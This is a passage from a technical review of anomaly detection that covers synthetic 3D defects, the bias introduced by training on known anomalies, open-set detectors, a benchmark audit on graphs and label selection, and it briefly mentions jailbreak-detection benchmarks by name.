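Here *d* is the direction of movement, *s* is +1 or −1, *B* is the largest displacement, and the weight *w* falls from 1 towards 0 with distance from the centre. Moving points straight out of the surface makes a bulge, and moving them inwards makes a dent. Stretching the affected area produces a ridge or a groove, and moving points along the surface makes it look sheared or dragged. The researchers defined eleven kinds of damage in four groups: simple bulges and dents; ridges, grooves, flat spots and craters; ripples and fields of tiny dimples; and movements along the surface. They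 then trained a detector on every combination of groups, using fifteen object categories from the Anomaly-ShapeNet dataset.

| Groups of damage in training | Lowest AUC | Average AUC | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 62.5% | 67.4% | 74.0% |
| Two | 73.8% | 78.9% | 83.3% |
| Three | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.0% |
| All four | – | 88.9% | – |

Training on more varied damage helped a great deal, up to three groups. Adding a fourth group, bulges and dents, did not change the AUC, although the detector located the damage more precisely. The best single group, ridges and craters, also contains the most kinds of damage (four of the eleven), so its lead may be another effect of variety and not a sign that ridges are especially informative.

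Other results in the same paper suggest that the table exaggerates the benefit. Balapour and Hach compared their full set with an older generator that makes only bulges and dents, which they describe as similar to their own first group. With the same detector on the same fifteen categories, the older generator reached 91.6% and the full set 97.0%. Yet in the table, bulges and dents alone score 62.5%. Much of the gap between 62.5% and 91.6% must come from some difference in training or in how the two programs shape a bulge. When the network's final layers were smaller, the full set often did worse than the older generator, and the researchers suggest that each kind of damage then gets too little training.

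The anomalies in Anomaly-ShapeNet are also synthetic, so the table shows how well training on one program's defects prepares a detector for another program's. On Real3D-AD, which contains scans of real objects, the full system scored 85.2%, and the detector it builds on scored 76.6%. That detector used the older generator, but Balapour and Hach changed its design as well as its training defects, so the new defects may not account for the whole gain. They acknowledge that their smooth deformations only approximate cracks and fine scratches, and can't represent stains or other flaws that leave the shape unchanged.

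*Physics-inspired Pseudo Anomaly Generation and Prototype Feature Guidance for 3D Anomaly Detection* (Ning, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses fewer kinds of damage but models each on a way products fail. Its bulges and dents fade smoothly from the centre. For holes, the program removes points and makes the surrounding surface sink, and for cracks it pulls the surface apart along a line. Bends follow a formula inspired by the theory of loaded beams. The complete system improved on earlier detectors by 8.4% on Anomaly-ShapeNet, but it also introduced a new network, so the realism of the defects may not be the reason.

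Ning and colleagues chose these five defect types partly because they are common in stamping, casting and moulding, which an engineer would know in advance. But the researchers also cite how often the types occur in public benchmarks, and they include more bulges and dents in training because these are more frequent and harder to detect. A manufacturer would need to collect some of its own defects before it could learn which ones are hard to detect.

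## Does training on known anomalies make a detector miss new kinds?

On the logistics containers, a small sample of real defects helped a linear classifier far more than synthetic ones did. But the training and test defects came from the same collection, so the experiment couldn't show how the classifier would handle a new kind of damage. It may miss such damage, just as the detector trained against readings near 5 accepted a reading of −6. To find out whether this happens with real data, researchers need to train a detector with and without known anomalies and compare the results for each type of anomaly.

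### Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) used three datasets to compare detectors trained with and without known anomalies. They trained Deep SVDD on normal data alone, and Deep SAD and HSC on the same normal data plus one class of known anomalies. They also trained an autoencoder on the normal data alone, and two variants of it on the normal data plus the known anomalies.

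For each detector, they set the threshold τ so that it flagged 5% of normal examples. They then measured recall, the share of anomalies that score above the threshold, separately for every class. Random guessing gives a recall of 5%. If *s* is the detector trained on normal data and *s*′ the one that also used known anomalies, the relative scoring bias is

ξ(*s*, *s*′) = recall(*s*′, τ′) − recall(*s*, τ)

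"Bias" here means the change in recall that results from training on known anomalies. If the share of dents caught rises from 45% to 60%, the bias for dents is +15 percentage points. If the share of rust spots caught falls from 60% to 45%, the bias for rust is −15 points.

Ye and colleagues also proved how many validation examples are enough to estimate this difference. If anomalies make up a share α of the examples and the estimate may be off by at most ε, the number grows in proportion to 1/(α²ε²). Halving the permitted error therefore takes four times as many examples, and anomalies that are ten times rarer take a hundred times as many. Fewer may be enough in practice. But a score for a single type of anomaly is imprecise if there are few examples of that type. With 25 examples and a recall of 50%, the standard error is 10 percentage points.

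### Narrow-band and wide-band radio misuse

Some of the largest losses occurred on measurements of mobile-phone spectrum. Each example records the signal at 128 frequencies over 125 time steps. The data contains normal use and four kinds of misuse, two in a narrow band of frequencies and two across a wide band. Ye and colleagues trained on 20,000 normal examples, adding 2,000 examples of one kind of misuse for Deep SAD.

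| Misuse in the test | Deep SVDD, normal data only | Deep SAD, with 10 ms narrow-band misuse | Deep SAD, with unobstructed wide-band misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow-band, 10 ms | 3% | 99% | 6% |
| Narrow-band, 5 ms | 2% | 93% | 3% |
| Wide-band, obstructed | 99% | 38% | 100% |
| Wide-band, unobstructed | 99% | 50% | 100% |

Training on one narrow-band signal made both narrow-band types easy to detect. It also lowered recall on the wide-band types by 61 and 49 points, although Deep SVDD had caught almost all of them without training on any known anomalies. The paper describes both drops as over 50%, which slightly overstates the smaller one. HSC lost about as much recall as Deep SAD, and both autoencoder variants fell from around 90% to around 50%, so the problem isn't specific to one loss function.

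Training on wide-band misuse did not visibly reduce detection of narrow-band misuse. This is weak evidence that such training is safe, because Deep SVDD already missed nearly all narrow-band misuse, so its recall could hardly have fallen further.

### Known anomalies close to the normal data

Ye and colleagues suggest that the harm depends on how closely the known anomalies resemble the normal data. They tested this on Fashion-MNIST with tops as the normal class. Shirts look much like tops, while sneakers do not. The table gives recall for Deep SVDD and for three versions of Deep SAD:

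| Class in the test | Normal data only | With shirts | With sneakers | With both, equally weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Ankle boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
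| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

With shirts in training, Deep SAD became very good at detecting pullovers and coats but missed most ankle boots, which people can tell from tops far more easily. One likely reason is that some tops look so much like shirts that they also score high once training pushes shirts away from the centre. The threshold must then rise to keep false alarms at 5%, and a boot's score may no longer reach it. Another likely reason is that features which help separate shirts from tops, such as a collar or a row of buttons, may not respond to boots. Ye and colleagues offer only the general explanation that anomalies close to the normal data change the scores more.

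Training on sneakers did little harm to Deep SAD and greatly improved its detection of sandals and bags. But most of the classes it didn't help, such as coats and pullovers, had low recall to begin with, so recall had little room to fall. Recall on trousers started higher, and it fell from 32% to 11% with HSC but barely changed with Deep SAD. Satellite images give better evidence that training on anomalies unlike the normal class can be safe. With very damp grey soil as the normal class, training Deep SAD on red soil improved detection of every other class, whereas training it on damp grey soil, which is more similar to the normal class, lowered recall on soil with vegetation stubble from 40% to 19%.

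Training on both shirts and sneakers kept most of the benefits of training on each alone. Trousers were still detected poorly under all three mixtures that Ye and colleagues tried, even though they don't closely resemble either training class.

### How an average hides the loss

When Deep SAD trained on shirts, its average recall on the other eight classes rose from 38% to 40%, even though its recall on boots fell by 63 points. Reporting only the average would suggest a slight improvement on unseen types and leave out this large loss. In the radio experiment, average recall over all four anomaly types rose from 51% to 70% with narrow-band training, but average recall on the other three types fell from 67% to 60%.

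An overall AUC can hide the same problem. If a share *w*ₖ of the test anomalies belongs to type *k*, then

AUC = Σ *w*ₖ AUCₖ

so high scores on common types can cancel a very low score on a rare one. Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, report an extreme case. Their training data contained eleven types of network attack, and the test added two more. One was SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input. The other was Heartbleed, which exploits a bug in encryption software to read a server's memory.

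| Attacks in the test | Plain classifier | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven known types, average AUC | 99.96% | 73.6% |
| SQL injection, unseen | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| Heartbleed, unseen | 7.2% | 98.6% |
| All thirteen types, average AUC | 92.8% | 75.4% |

The plain classifier is far ahead on average, but it ranks Heartbleed as more normal than legitimate traffic in about 93% of pairs. Averaging only the two unseen types would also mislead, because the result, 53%, is close to what guessing would give. SQL injection was probably easy because the training data included two other attacks on websites. The exact figure for Heartbleed is uncertain because the attack is very rare in this traffic. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, found only 11 examples in another version of the data and left them out.

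Reporting AUC by type still doesn't show whether a detector works at an acceptable false-alarm rate. Zaro trained XGBoost, a classifier built from decision trees, without any examples of port scans, in which an attacker probes a computer for open connections. Its AUC on port scans was 94.9%, but it caught only 10% of them when allowed to flag at most 1% of legitimate traffic. Most of the scans scored higher than most legitimate traffic, but lower than the highest-scoring 1% of it.

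### Coloured digits

Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024), in *Reimagining Anomalies*, compared a narrow set of real anomalies with a broad set of outliers. They copied handwritten digits in seven colours and defined two kinds of normal image, red digits and the digit 1 in any colour. A green 7 is anomalous, but a red 7 and a green 1 are normal.

A plain classifier trained against handwritten letters in the same seven colours had an AUC of 98%, although no letters appear in the test. Another, trained against real anomalies that were all blue, had an AUC of 75%. If blue digits made up one sixth of the test anomalies and the second classifier ranked them perfectly, its average AUC on the other five colours was only 70%.

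This can happen because the rule "blue and not a one" separates the blue anomalies in the training data from the normal images just as well as the intended rule, "not red and not a one". Nothing in the training set shows that a yellow eight is anomalous.

Liznerski and colleagues generated counterfactual images to examine what the classifiers had learned. A second network altered each anomaly in two different ways, each time changing it as little as possible until the classifier scored it as normal. For the classifier trained on letters, the network recoloured the digit red or reshaped it into a one, either of which would make it normal. For the classifier trained on blue anomalies, a blue zero, a kind included in training, became roughly recognisable as a normal digit, but a cyan five and a yellow eight did not. The researchers conclude that this classifier had learned to treat blue as anomalous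 and didn't generalise to other colours.

The images are weaker evidence than the AUC. The network that generates them also trains on the detector's training anomalies, so it probably had less varied training data in the blue case. Some of the poor images may be due to that network rather than the detector.

The letters also differ from the blue digits in two ways at once. They aren't real anomalies, and they are more varied, with seven colours and many shapes. Training against only blue letters, or against real anomalies in several colours, would separate the two effects. The letters are also well suited to the task because they consist of the same kind of pen strokes as the digits, so the result doesn't show that any collection of unrelated images would beat real anomalies.

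### Variety and distance

These results fit the success of random photographs, which are so varied that no cue as simple as "blue" separates them all from airplanes.

Training outliers close to the normal data can help or harm a detector, depending on how varied they are. Many different kinds help it learn the limits of the normal data in many directions. If they are all of one kind, the detector learns the limits in only one direction and can get worse in others, as happened with the shirts. The worst single outliers found for BCE also tended to share colours with the normal class. A single class of distant outliers is often less risky, which may be why training on beavers still produced a good detector for cars.

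Training on a narrow set of real anomalies can therefore work worse than training on a broad set of irrelevant images. But it can work much better when the anomalies the detector meets after deployment resemble the known ones, particularly for product defects, which random images hardly help to detect.

In *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data*, Wang (2026) tested the effect of variety more directly. ATLAS is a particle detector at CERN, and its operators must decide whether the collisions recorded in each block of roughly a minute are usable. Wang added eight types of simulated hardware fault to real recordings, including dead regions and noisy sensors, then trained a classifier on seven types and tested it on the eighth. In another version, half of the artificial training faults were generic losses, excesses or shifts in measured energy, with random positions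 and sizes.

| Training | Known types caught | Unseen types caught |
|---|---|---|
| Specific faults | 43% | 18% |
| Specific and generic faults | 40% | 34% |
| Generic faults only | – | 36% |
| No training on faults | – | 25% |

All figures are for a false alarm rate of about 1%. The last row is a scan that uses fixed filters designed to find the patterns hardware failures tend to produce. The classifier trained on specific faults did worse than this scan on new types of fault, while the versions whose training included generic faults did better. The generic-only version's lead is less certain because one unusual recording strongly affects it.

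The classifier trained on specific faults could miss even severe faults when their type was missing from training. It caught all of the strongest noisy-sensor faults when it had trained on that type, but only 54% when it had not. Wang's explanation is that, without noisy-sensor faults, the largest deviations in the training data were mostly harmless oddities. With generic faults in training, the classifier caught at least 99% of the strongest noisy-sensor faults.

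### Unseen types in security, medicine and language-model monitoring

Known anomalies don't always make a detector worse on new ones than normal data alone would. Zaro trained several detectors on five families of network attack and tested them on a sixth, repeating this for all six families. With every family in training, the supervised detectors caught at least 99.9% of attacks. The table shows how many attacks they caught from families missing from training, at 1% false alarms, beside two detectors that trained only on legitimate traffic:

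| Unseen family | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Isolation forest, normal only | Autoencoder, normal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 99% | 98% | 4% | 0.3% | 5% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| Port scan | 48% | 10% | 6% | 61% | 18% |
| Password guessing | 57% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all six | 76% | 40% | 26% | 11% | 5% |

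All three supervised detectors beat those trained only on normal data on average, except on port scans, where the isolation forest caught more than any supervised detector. An isolation forest flags examples that a few random splits can separate from the rest. The supervised and normal-only detectors are not matched pairs like Deep SVDD and Deep SAD, so the differences may come from the models as well as the training data. The results also varied widely between runs that differed only in random sampling and initialisation. The random forest caught over 80% of unseen port scans in two of the five runs but only about 25% in the other three.

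Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, varied the share of test anomalies that belonged to unseen types, using tabular data. When the known anomalies lay far from the normal data and the unseen ones close to it, methods designed for a few labelled anomalies did best if every test anomaly was of a known type. As the share of unseen types grew, their performance dropped sharply, below that of general-purpose classifiers. This is consistent with the sneaker experiment, where distant anomalies did little harm to Deep SAD but hardly helped it detect coats and pullovers.

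The detector with the better overall score can be the wrong choice if new failures are the main concern. In a time-series experiment in *IMPACT* (2026), one method had an AUC of 97.1% on the anomaly type used in training and 60.7% on unseen types. Another had 53.7% on the training type and 74.5% on unseen types. The first method has a much higher simple average, but it did clearly worse on the unseen types.

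*Mixture Prototype Flow Matching for Open-Set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) tests detectors on new kinds of anomaly with a "hard" protocol, in which all the training anomalies come from one category. It uses nine datasets, including brain scans and images of the digestive tract. But a low score on an unseen disease doesn't alone show that training on known anomalies caused it, because some diseases are harder to detect however the detector is trained. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Diseases in the Female Pelvis* (2026), a detector trained without examples of disease reached an AUC of 83% on cysts of the cervix but only 65% on benign tumours of the womb. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) also found large differences between types of lesion, and no method was best for all of them. Separating the effect of training from the difficulty of the disease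 requires a baseline trained only on normal data for each disease, as in the experiments of Ye and colleagues.

Similar tests exist for jailbreaks, inputs designed to get around a language model's safety training. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) holds out each of five jailbreak types in turn. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports both the average AUC and the lowest AUC across attack types. One existing detector averaged 55% over five attack types, with scores from 36% to 92%.

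Holding out a type may still make new failures look easier to detect than they are. Every supervised detector in Zaro's table caught distributed denial of service, but those attacks resemble the ordinary denial-of-service attacks that remained in training. Wang acknowledges that the generic faults share broad mechanisms with the eight specific types, so an unseen type in that test has a new pattern but a familiar cause. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) points out that the records from which types are held out are also skewed. They over-represent severe and easily recognised failures, while slow or subtle ones often go unrecorded. In one of the paper's examples, a supervised detector missed a sensor reading that drifted downwards, because no failure in its training data had gone in that direction.

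## Can one detector use known anomalies and still catch unknown ones?

The classifier trained against readings near 5 accepted a reading of −6 because its reference distribution puts almost no anomalies there. In *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, Lau, Zhou and colleagues propose training on uniform noise as well as the known anomalies, so that the training data includes some anomalies everywhere.

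### A mixture of known anomalies and noise

Let h₋ be the density of the known anomalies and s̃ their share of the training anomalies. If the data are scaled to fit in a box of volume 1, uniform noise has a density of 1, and the reference distribution becomes

h₂(x) = s̃ h₋(x) + (1 − s̃)

With s̃ = 1 this is ordinary training on known anomalies, and with s̃ = 0 it is one-class training against a constant density.

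In the earlier example, normal readings follow N(0,1). Suppose half of the training anomalies follow N(5,1) and the other half are spread evenly from −10 to 10. With ρ = 1, the best test accepts readings between about −2.35 and 2.28.

| Reference distribution | Readings accepted | Normal readings flagged | N(5,1) anomalies missed | Evenly spread anomalies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−10, 10] | Between −2.04 and 2.04 | 4.2% | 0.15% | 20% |
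| N(5,1) | Below 2.5 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 62.5% |
| Half of each | Between −2.35 and 2.28 | 2.1% | 0.3% | 23% |

The mixture rejects a reading of −6, where the ratio of normal to anomalous density drops from about 3 × 10¹⁸ to about 2 × 10⁻⁷. In the ideal case, one noise point per million training anomalies would be enough to reject −6, but a real network would then have almost no examples to learn this from.

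Noise does little to help detect subtle anomalies of an unknown kind. If new anomalies followed N(1,1), the test based on the mixture would miss 90% of them, because most of their readings are also common in normal data.

### The convergence theorem

Noise also makes it easier to prove that a network will learn the right boundary. The ideal classifier outputs h₁/(h₁ + h₂), which is undefined wherever both densities are zero. Suppose normal readings lie between 0 and 0.3 and known anomalies between 0.7 and 1. Without noise, a network can put its boundary anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 and make no training errors. With noise in the mixture, h₂ is at least 1 − s̃ everywhere, so the ideal output is always defined, and it varies smoothly if h₁ and h₋ do.

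Lau and colleagues use this to prove that a ReLU network's error approaches that of the best possible test as the training data grow. The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The data lie in a bounded region.
- The ideal output changes smoothly from one input to the next. A number α measures how smoothly.
- Few inputs are close calls, where the ideal classifier is nearly undecided. A number q measures how few.
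- The network grows at a suitable rate with the data, and training finds the best network of that size.
- The anomalies in use follow the same mixture as those in training.

If the numbers of normal examples, known anomalies and noise points all grow in proportion to *n*, the excess error shrinks, apart from logarithmic factors, at least as fast as

*n*^(−α(q+1) / (α(q+2) + *d*))

where *d* is the number of dimensions. The rate is optimal in the sense that no method can guarantee a faster one under the same smoothness and close-call assumptions.

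The dimension appears only in the denominator, so the exponent approaches zero as *d* grows. With α = 1 and q = 1, it is −2/(*d* + 3):

| Dimensions | Exponent | Data needed to halve the guaranteed excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 4 times as much |
| 10 | −0.15 | About 90 times as much |
| 100 | −0.02 | About 3 × 10¹⁵ times as much |

The guarantee is therefore useless in practice for a hundred measurements. The method may still work there, because the bound covers the worst data that satisfy the assumptions, and real measurements are often so strongly related that they vary in far fewer than a hundred directions. But with this many dimensions, only experiments can justify adding noise.

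### What noise added in practice

Lau and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, including network traffic, product defects from MVTec AD, and AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests to language models. Adding noise improved a plain classifier on 19 of 24 unseen categories. If noise made no difference, a result at least this good would occur about 1 time in 300, but this calculation assumes the categories are independent, and those from the same dataset aren't.

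Some of the largest gains were on network attacks. Average precision rose from 0.345 to 0.793 on denial of service and from 0.180 to 0.649 on probing, in which an attacker looks for weak points. These gains are surprising because uniform noise covers a space with many dimensions so poorly. The known anomalies may explain part of them, because they already force the network to learn features of the traffic, so it no longer has to learn everything from the noise.

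The effect on the known attack is less clear, because the paper's text and tables differ on which attack was known. According to the text, it was remote access, and noise improved the detection of privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains an administrator's powers. But both tables list privilege escalation as the known attack, and its average precision falls from 0.609 to 0.486 with noise. If the tables are right, noise made the classifier much better at detecting two unseen attacks and worse at detecting the one it had trained on. This trade-off is plausible, since noise moves part of the reference distribution away from the known attack.

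Deep SAD gave mixed results with added noise, possibly because its ball-shaped region already rejects some distant inputs, which leaves less for noise to correct.

Noise is also only one choice for the broad part of the mixture. Wang's generic faults played the same role in the particle-detector experiment.

### Separate scores for separate kinds of anomaly

In *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans*, Ding, Pang and Shen (2022) address a task they call open-set supervised anomaly detection, in which a detector trains on normal data and a few known anomalies and must then detect both known and unseen types. They trained on several kinds of anomaly without merging them into one class.

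Their detector, DRA, passes an image through a ResNet-18 and computes four scores from the resulting features:

*s(x)* = *g*(known) + *g*(synthetic) + *g*(residual) − *g*(normal)

The known-anomaly score comes from a small classifier trained on the labelled defects. It rates each patch of the image and averages the highest 10% of the ratings, because a defect usually covers only a small area. The synthetic score works the same way, but its classifier trains on normal images with a recoloured rectangle pasted into them. For the residual score, DRA subtracts the image's features from the average features of five normal reference images, and another classifier scores the difference. The last score measures how normal the image looks as a whole.

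A defect unlike any known one can still get a high total score through its synthetic or residual score. However, the residual classifier also trains on the known and synthetic anomalies, so it learns how those anomalies differ from normal data, and a new defect may differ in another way.

Ding and colleagues tested this with one or ten labelled anomalies from a single type. They removed that type from the test, leaving only unseen types, and repeated the experiment for the different types. Their baseline, KDAD, trains only on normal images. DevNet also trains on known anomalies but has no specific mechanism for unseen types. The table also includes a recent successor, MPFM, from *Mixture Prototype Flow Matching for Open-Set Supervised Anomaly Detection*. All figures are AUCs on unseen types.

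| Test images | KDAD, no anomalies | DevNet, 10 anomalies | DRA, 1 anomaly | DRA, 10 anomalies | MPFM, 10 anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 77.9% | 84.7% | 90.1% | 93.5% | 96.6% |
| Metal nuts | 73.4% | 96.5% | 93.2% | 94.5% | 98.3% |
| Woven fabric | 58.0% | 68.3% | 68.4% | 73.3% | 81.6% |
| Solar cells | 73.7% | 70.2% | 70.3% | 76.6% | 83.2% |
| Mars rover images | 64.4% | 58.8% | 66.7% | 69.5% | 81.5% |
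| Digestive tract | 40.3% | 82.2% | 70.0% | 84.4% | 87.3% |

With ten known anomalies, DRA beat KDAD on all six tests. DevNet, also with ten, beat KDAD on four of the six and beat DRA on metal nuts, so examples of one defect can evidently help a network detect others. Ding and colleagues write that existing supervised detectors usually did worse than KDAD on unseen types, but their DevNet results with ten examples are more favourable than that.

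KDAD is also a weak baseline, averaging 86.1% across MVTec AD. With ten known anomalies drawn from random defect types, DRA reached 95.9% and MPFM 98.2%. SubspaceAD reached 97.1% with a single normal image and no anomalies, and Dinomaly2 reached 99.9% with all the normal images. The comparison is rough, because DRA and MPFM use the much older ResNet-18 and their tests leave out the defects used in training. Still, better pretrained features have helped more on this benchmark than a few known defects have. These experiments don't show how much known defects would help a detector that already uses such features.

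### Which parts of DRA matter

When Ding and colleagues kept only the known-anomaly score, the AUC on unseen carpet defects was 78.8%. Adding the synthetic score raised it to 82.4%, and the complete detector reached 93.5%. On the digestive tract images, however, adding the synthetic score lowered the AUC from 80.6% to 73.0%. Then adding the normality score raised it to 83.5%, and the complete detector reached 84.4%.

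The best source of training anomalies for the synthetic score also depended on the images:

| Training anomalies for the synthetic score | Carpet | Woven fabric | Solar cells | Digestive tract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted rectangles | 93.5% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 75.1% |
| Photographs of other products | 74.9% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 83.3% |
| Photographs from a glaucoma database | 77.9% | 63.3% | 67.6% | 84.4% |

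Pasted rectangles worked better for defects, as they had when training used no known anomalies, and outside images worked better for disease. Ding and colleagues suggest that the glaucoma images helped because they provide medically relevant features, but this explains little of the gain, since photographs of industrial products did almost as well. A more likely explanation is that pasted rectangles imitate inflamed tissue poorly. Pasting thin strips instead reached 82.4%.

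### Later open-set detectors

*Anomaly Heterogeneity Learning for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2023) argues that earlier detectors treat their few known anomalies as samples from one distribution, though new anomalies can come from any distribution. Its method, AHL, uses the known anomalies to simulate many anomaly distributions and trains a single detector on them.

Another line of work models the normal data more precisely. *Distribution Prototype Diffusion Learning for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) introduced DPDL, which learns to move the features of normal images towards a set of simple Gaussian distributions. MPFM replaces these with a connected mixture of 32 Gaussians. A network learns to move each normal example towards the mixture, while training pushes known anomalies away from it. A new image gets a high anomaly score if it ends up where the mixture's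 density is low. The mixture is meant to avoid false alarms on rare but normal products, which a model with a single cluster would treat as outliers.

*Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection* (2026) extends the task to three-dimensional data. It varies the number of labelled anomalies to measure how much supervision helps, and tests only on normal examples and unseen anomaly types.

MPFM has the highest average in every test in its paper. With ten known anomalies, its lead over DPDL on unseen anomaly types ranges from 0.5 points on metal nuts to 3.7 on the rover images. But the scores for the earlier detectors come from the papers that introduced them, not from new runs under the same conditions. An audit of similar detectors for graph data shows how much this can affect scores.

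### An audit of open-set detectors on graphs

A graph is a set of items with links between them. In a graph of bank accounts linked by payments, an anomaly might be an account used for fraud. In *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner*, Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026) examined how researchers compare open-set detectors on graphs. They retrained two recent detectors, DEMO and NSReg, and built a third, OUTPOST, whose parts they could remove one at a time.

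All three detectors trained on the same examples, 50 anomalies of one class and 5% of the normal nodes, with ten random seeds for each graph. On graphs with several anomaly classes, the researchers used each class in turn as the known one. They recorded 40 predictions, and what result would refute each, before the runs that tested them. Of these, 17 were right, 12 were wrong, and the other 11 had mixed or inconclusive outcomes or needed revision.

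The audit's main question is when to stop training. A network's performance rises and falls as it trains, so researchers have to choose which version to report. Hossain and colleagues scored every run in two ways. The first takes the highest AUC reached on the test data at any point in training, which they believe is how the published scores were produced. This is impossible in practice because it requires labels for the unseen anomalies. The second, which a user could follow, picks the version that does best on separate validation data containing 30 more anomalies of the known class.

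| Graph | Source of the anomalies | Leader, best version on test data | Leader, version chosen on validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | Relabelled classes | DEMO, 88.8% | NSReg, 79.3% |
| Computers | Relabelled classes | OUTPOST, 85.1% | NSReg, 78.5% |
| CS | Relabelled classes | OUTPOST, 98.4% | OUTPOST, 93.9% |
| Citation network | Relabelled classes | NSReg, 65.3% | NSReg, 63.0% |
| Yelp | Observed fraud | OUTPOST, 74.5% | OUTPOST, 74.3% |
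| Amazon | Observed fraud | NSReg, 95.9% | NSReg, 95.4% |
| T-Finance | Observed fraud | NSReg, 92.4% | NSReg, 91.6% |

"Relabelled classes" are ordinary node categories with few members that the researchers declared anomalous, much as one-vs-rest tests treat frogs as anomalies. An eighth graph was too large for DEMO and NSReg.

The choice of rule changed which detector ranked first on two of the seven graphs. On Photo, DEMO fell from first to last as its AUC dropped from 88.8% to 77.4%, though the differences between detectors on that graph were small compared with the variation between runs. On the three small graphs with relabelled classes, the unrealistic rule raised OUTPOST's AUC by 4.5 to 8.0 points, more than nearly all the differences between OUTPOST and the other two detectors under that rule. On the graphs with real fraud, it raised OUTPOST's AUC by at most 1.4 points.

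Hossain and colleagues attribute this contrast to how the benchmarks obtained their anomalies. Another possible cause is that the validation anomalies all belong to the known class. On graphs with relabelled classes, the test also contains unseen classes, which the version that looks best in validation may detect poorly. The fraud graphs have only one anomaly class, so validation and test contain the same kind of anomaly. In line with this explanation, the bonus on Photo rose to 17.8 points when the researchers scored only the unseen classes. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the two large graphs with relabelled classes had bonuses of only about 2 points. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that three fraud graphs are too few to separate the source of the anomalies from other differences.

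Scores copied from earlier papers also proved unreliable. On all four graphs that allowed a comparison, NSReg scored 3.7 to 9.7 points higher in the new runs than in the published results. DEMO scored 6.6 points lower than published on Computers and 2.0 points higher on CS. Differences this large would change the ranking of MPFM and its predecessors, although nobody has shown that the image results contain similar errors.

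The audit also casts doubt on pseudo-labelling, a common technique in which a detector trains on its own confident predictions for unlabelled nodes as if they were correct labels. It raised OUTPOST's score by 3.8 to 6.5 points on the small graphs with relabelled classes. On real fraud it gave no benefit, and removing it improved the AUC by 0.6 points on Yelp and 1.0 on T-Finance. Confident predictions about a relabelled class tend to be right because its members resemble one another, but fraudsters may not.

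These results don't show how well any detector finds new kinds of fraud, because the fraud graphs contain no unseen type. The researchers also built OUTPOST themselves, though the stricter rule reduced the number of graphs on which it leads from three to two.

### Choosing which examples to label

When only a few anomalies can be labeled, experiments by Ding and colleagues suggest that it helps to include varied types. DRA's AUC on fabric defects was 89.3% with ten labeled examples drawn at random from all types, but 73.3% with ten from a single type. On the rover images, the figures were 84.8% and 69.5%. Part of the gap reflects a harder test, because every test anomaly in the single-type setting is of an unseen type. The two settings gave nearly the same result on carpets and digestive tract images.

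A developer can't ask for one example of each type of anomaly before anyone knows the types. The developer usually has a large pool of unlabelled data and an expert who can inspect some of it. If the expert labels the examples with the highest anomaly scores, this finds anomalies quickly, but it may keep finding the same kind, and it never finds anomalies that the detector ranks as normal.

Görnitz, Kloft and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection*, therefore combined two criteria for choosing which examples to label. Their method selects examples close to the detector's boundary, where a label settles an uncertain case, and examples in regions with few labels, where a new kind of attack might appear.

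Aodong Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anomaly Detection under Labeling Budget Constraints*, worked out when a few labels are enough to rank the remaining data correctly. Suppose every unlabelled example lies within a distance δ of a labelled example of the same class (normal or anomalous), and the anomaly score changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. An unlabelled example's score then differs from that of its labelled neighbour by at most *L*δ. If every labelled anomaly scores at least 2*L*δ higher than every labelled normal example, the unlabelled anomalies can't score below the unlabelled normal examples.

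For instance, if *L* = 2 and δ = 0.1, the required gap is 0.4. If labelled anomalies score at least 0.9 and labelled normal examples score at most 0.4, then unlabelled anomalies score at least 0.7 and unlabelled normal examples score at most 0.6.

A smaller δ makes the condition easier to meet, so the labelled examples should be spread out to cover the data. The method picks each new example at random but favours those far from the ones already chosen. It then trains on the whole pool, inferring the missing labels as it goes and using the expert's answers to estimate how many anomalies the pool contains.

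This can reveal unnoticed types of anomaly already in the pool. It is not guaranteed to catch a type that first appears later, because that type may lie far from every labelled example.

### Why no method can guarantee detection

Better training can't remove this gap entirely. Suppose a factory has unlimited normal readings from N(0,1), and the anomalies follow either N(1,1) or N(−1,1), but nobody knows which. An engineer who knew could flag readings above 0.5 in the first case or below −0.5 in the second, and either way would misclassify 31% of normal readings and 31% of anomalies.

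The normal readings are the same in both cases, so a detector can't learn from them which rule is right. A detector that has to work in both cases does best, on average, by flagging readings more than about 1.09 from zero. It then misjudges 28% of normal readings and 52% of anomalies, an average of 40%. Any other rule has an average error of at least 40% in one of the two cases, even if the detector is trained on more normal data.

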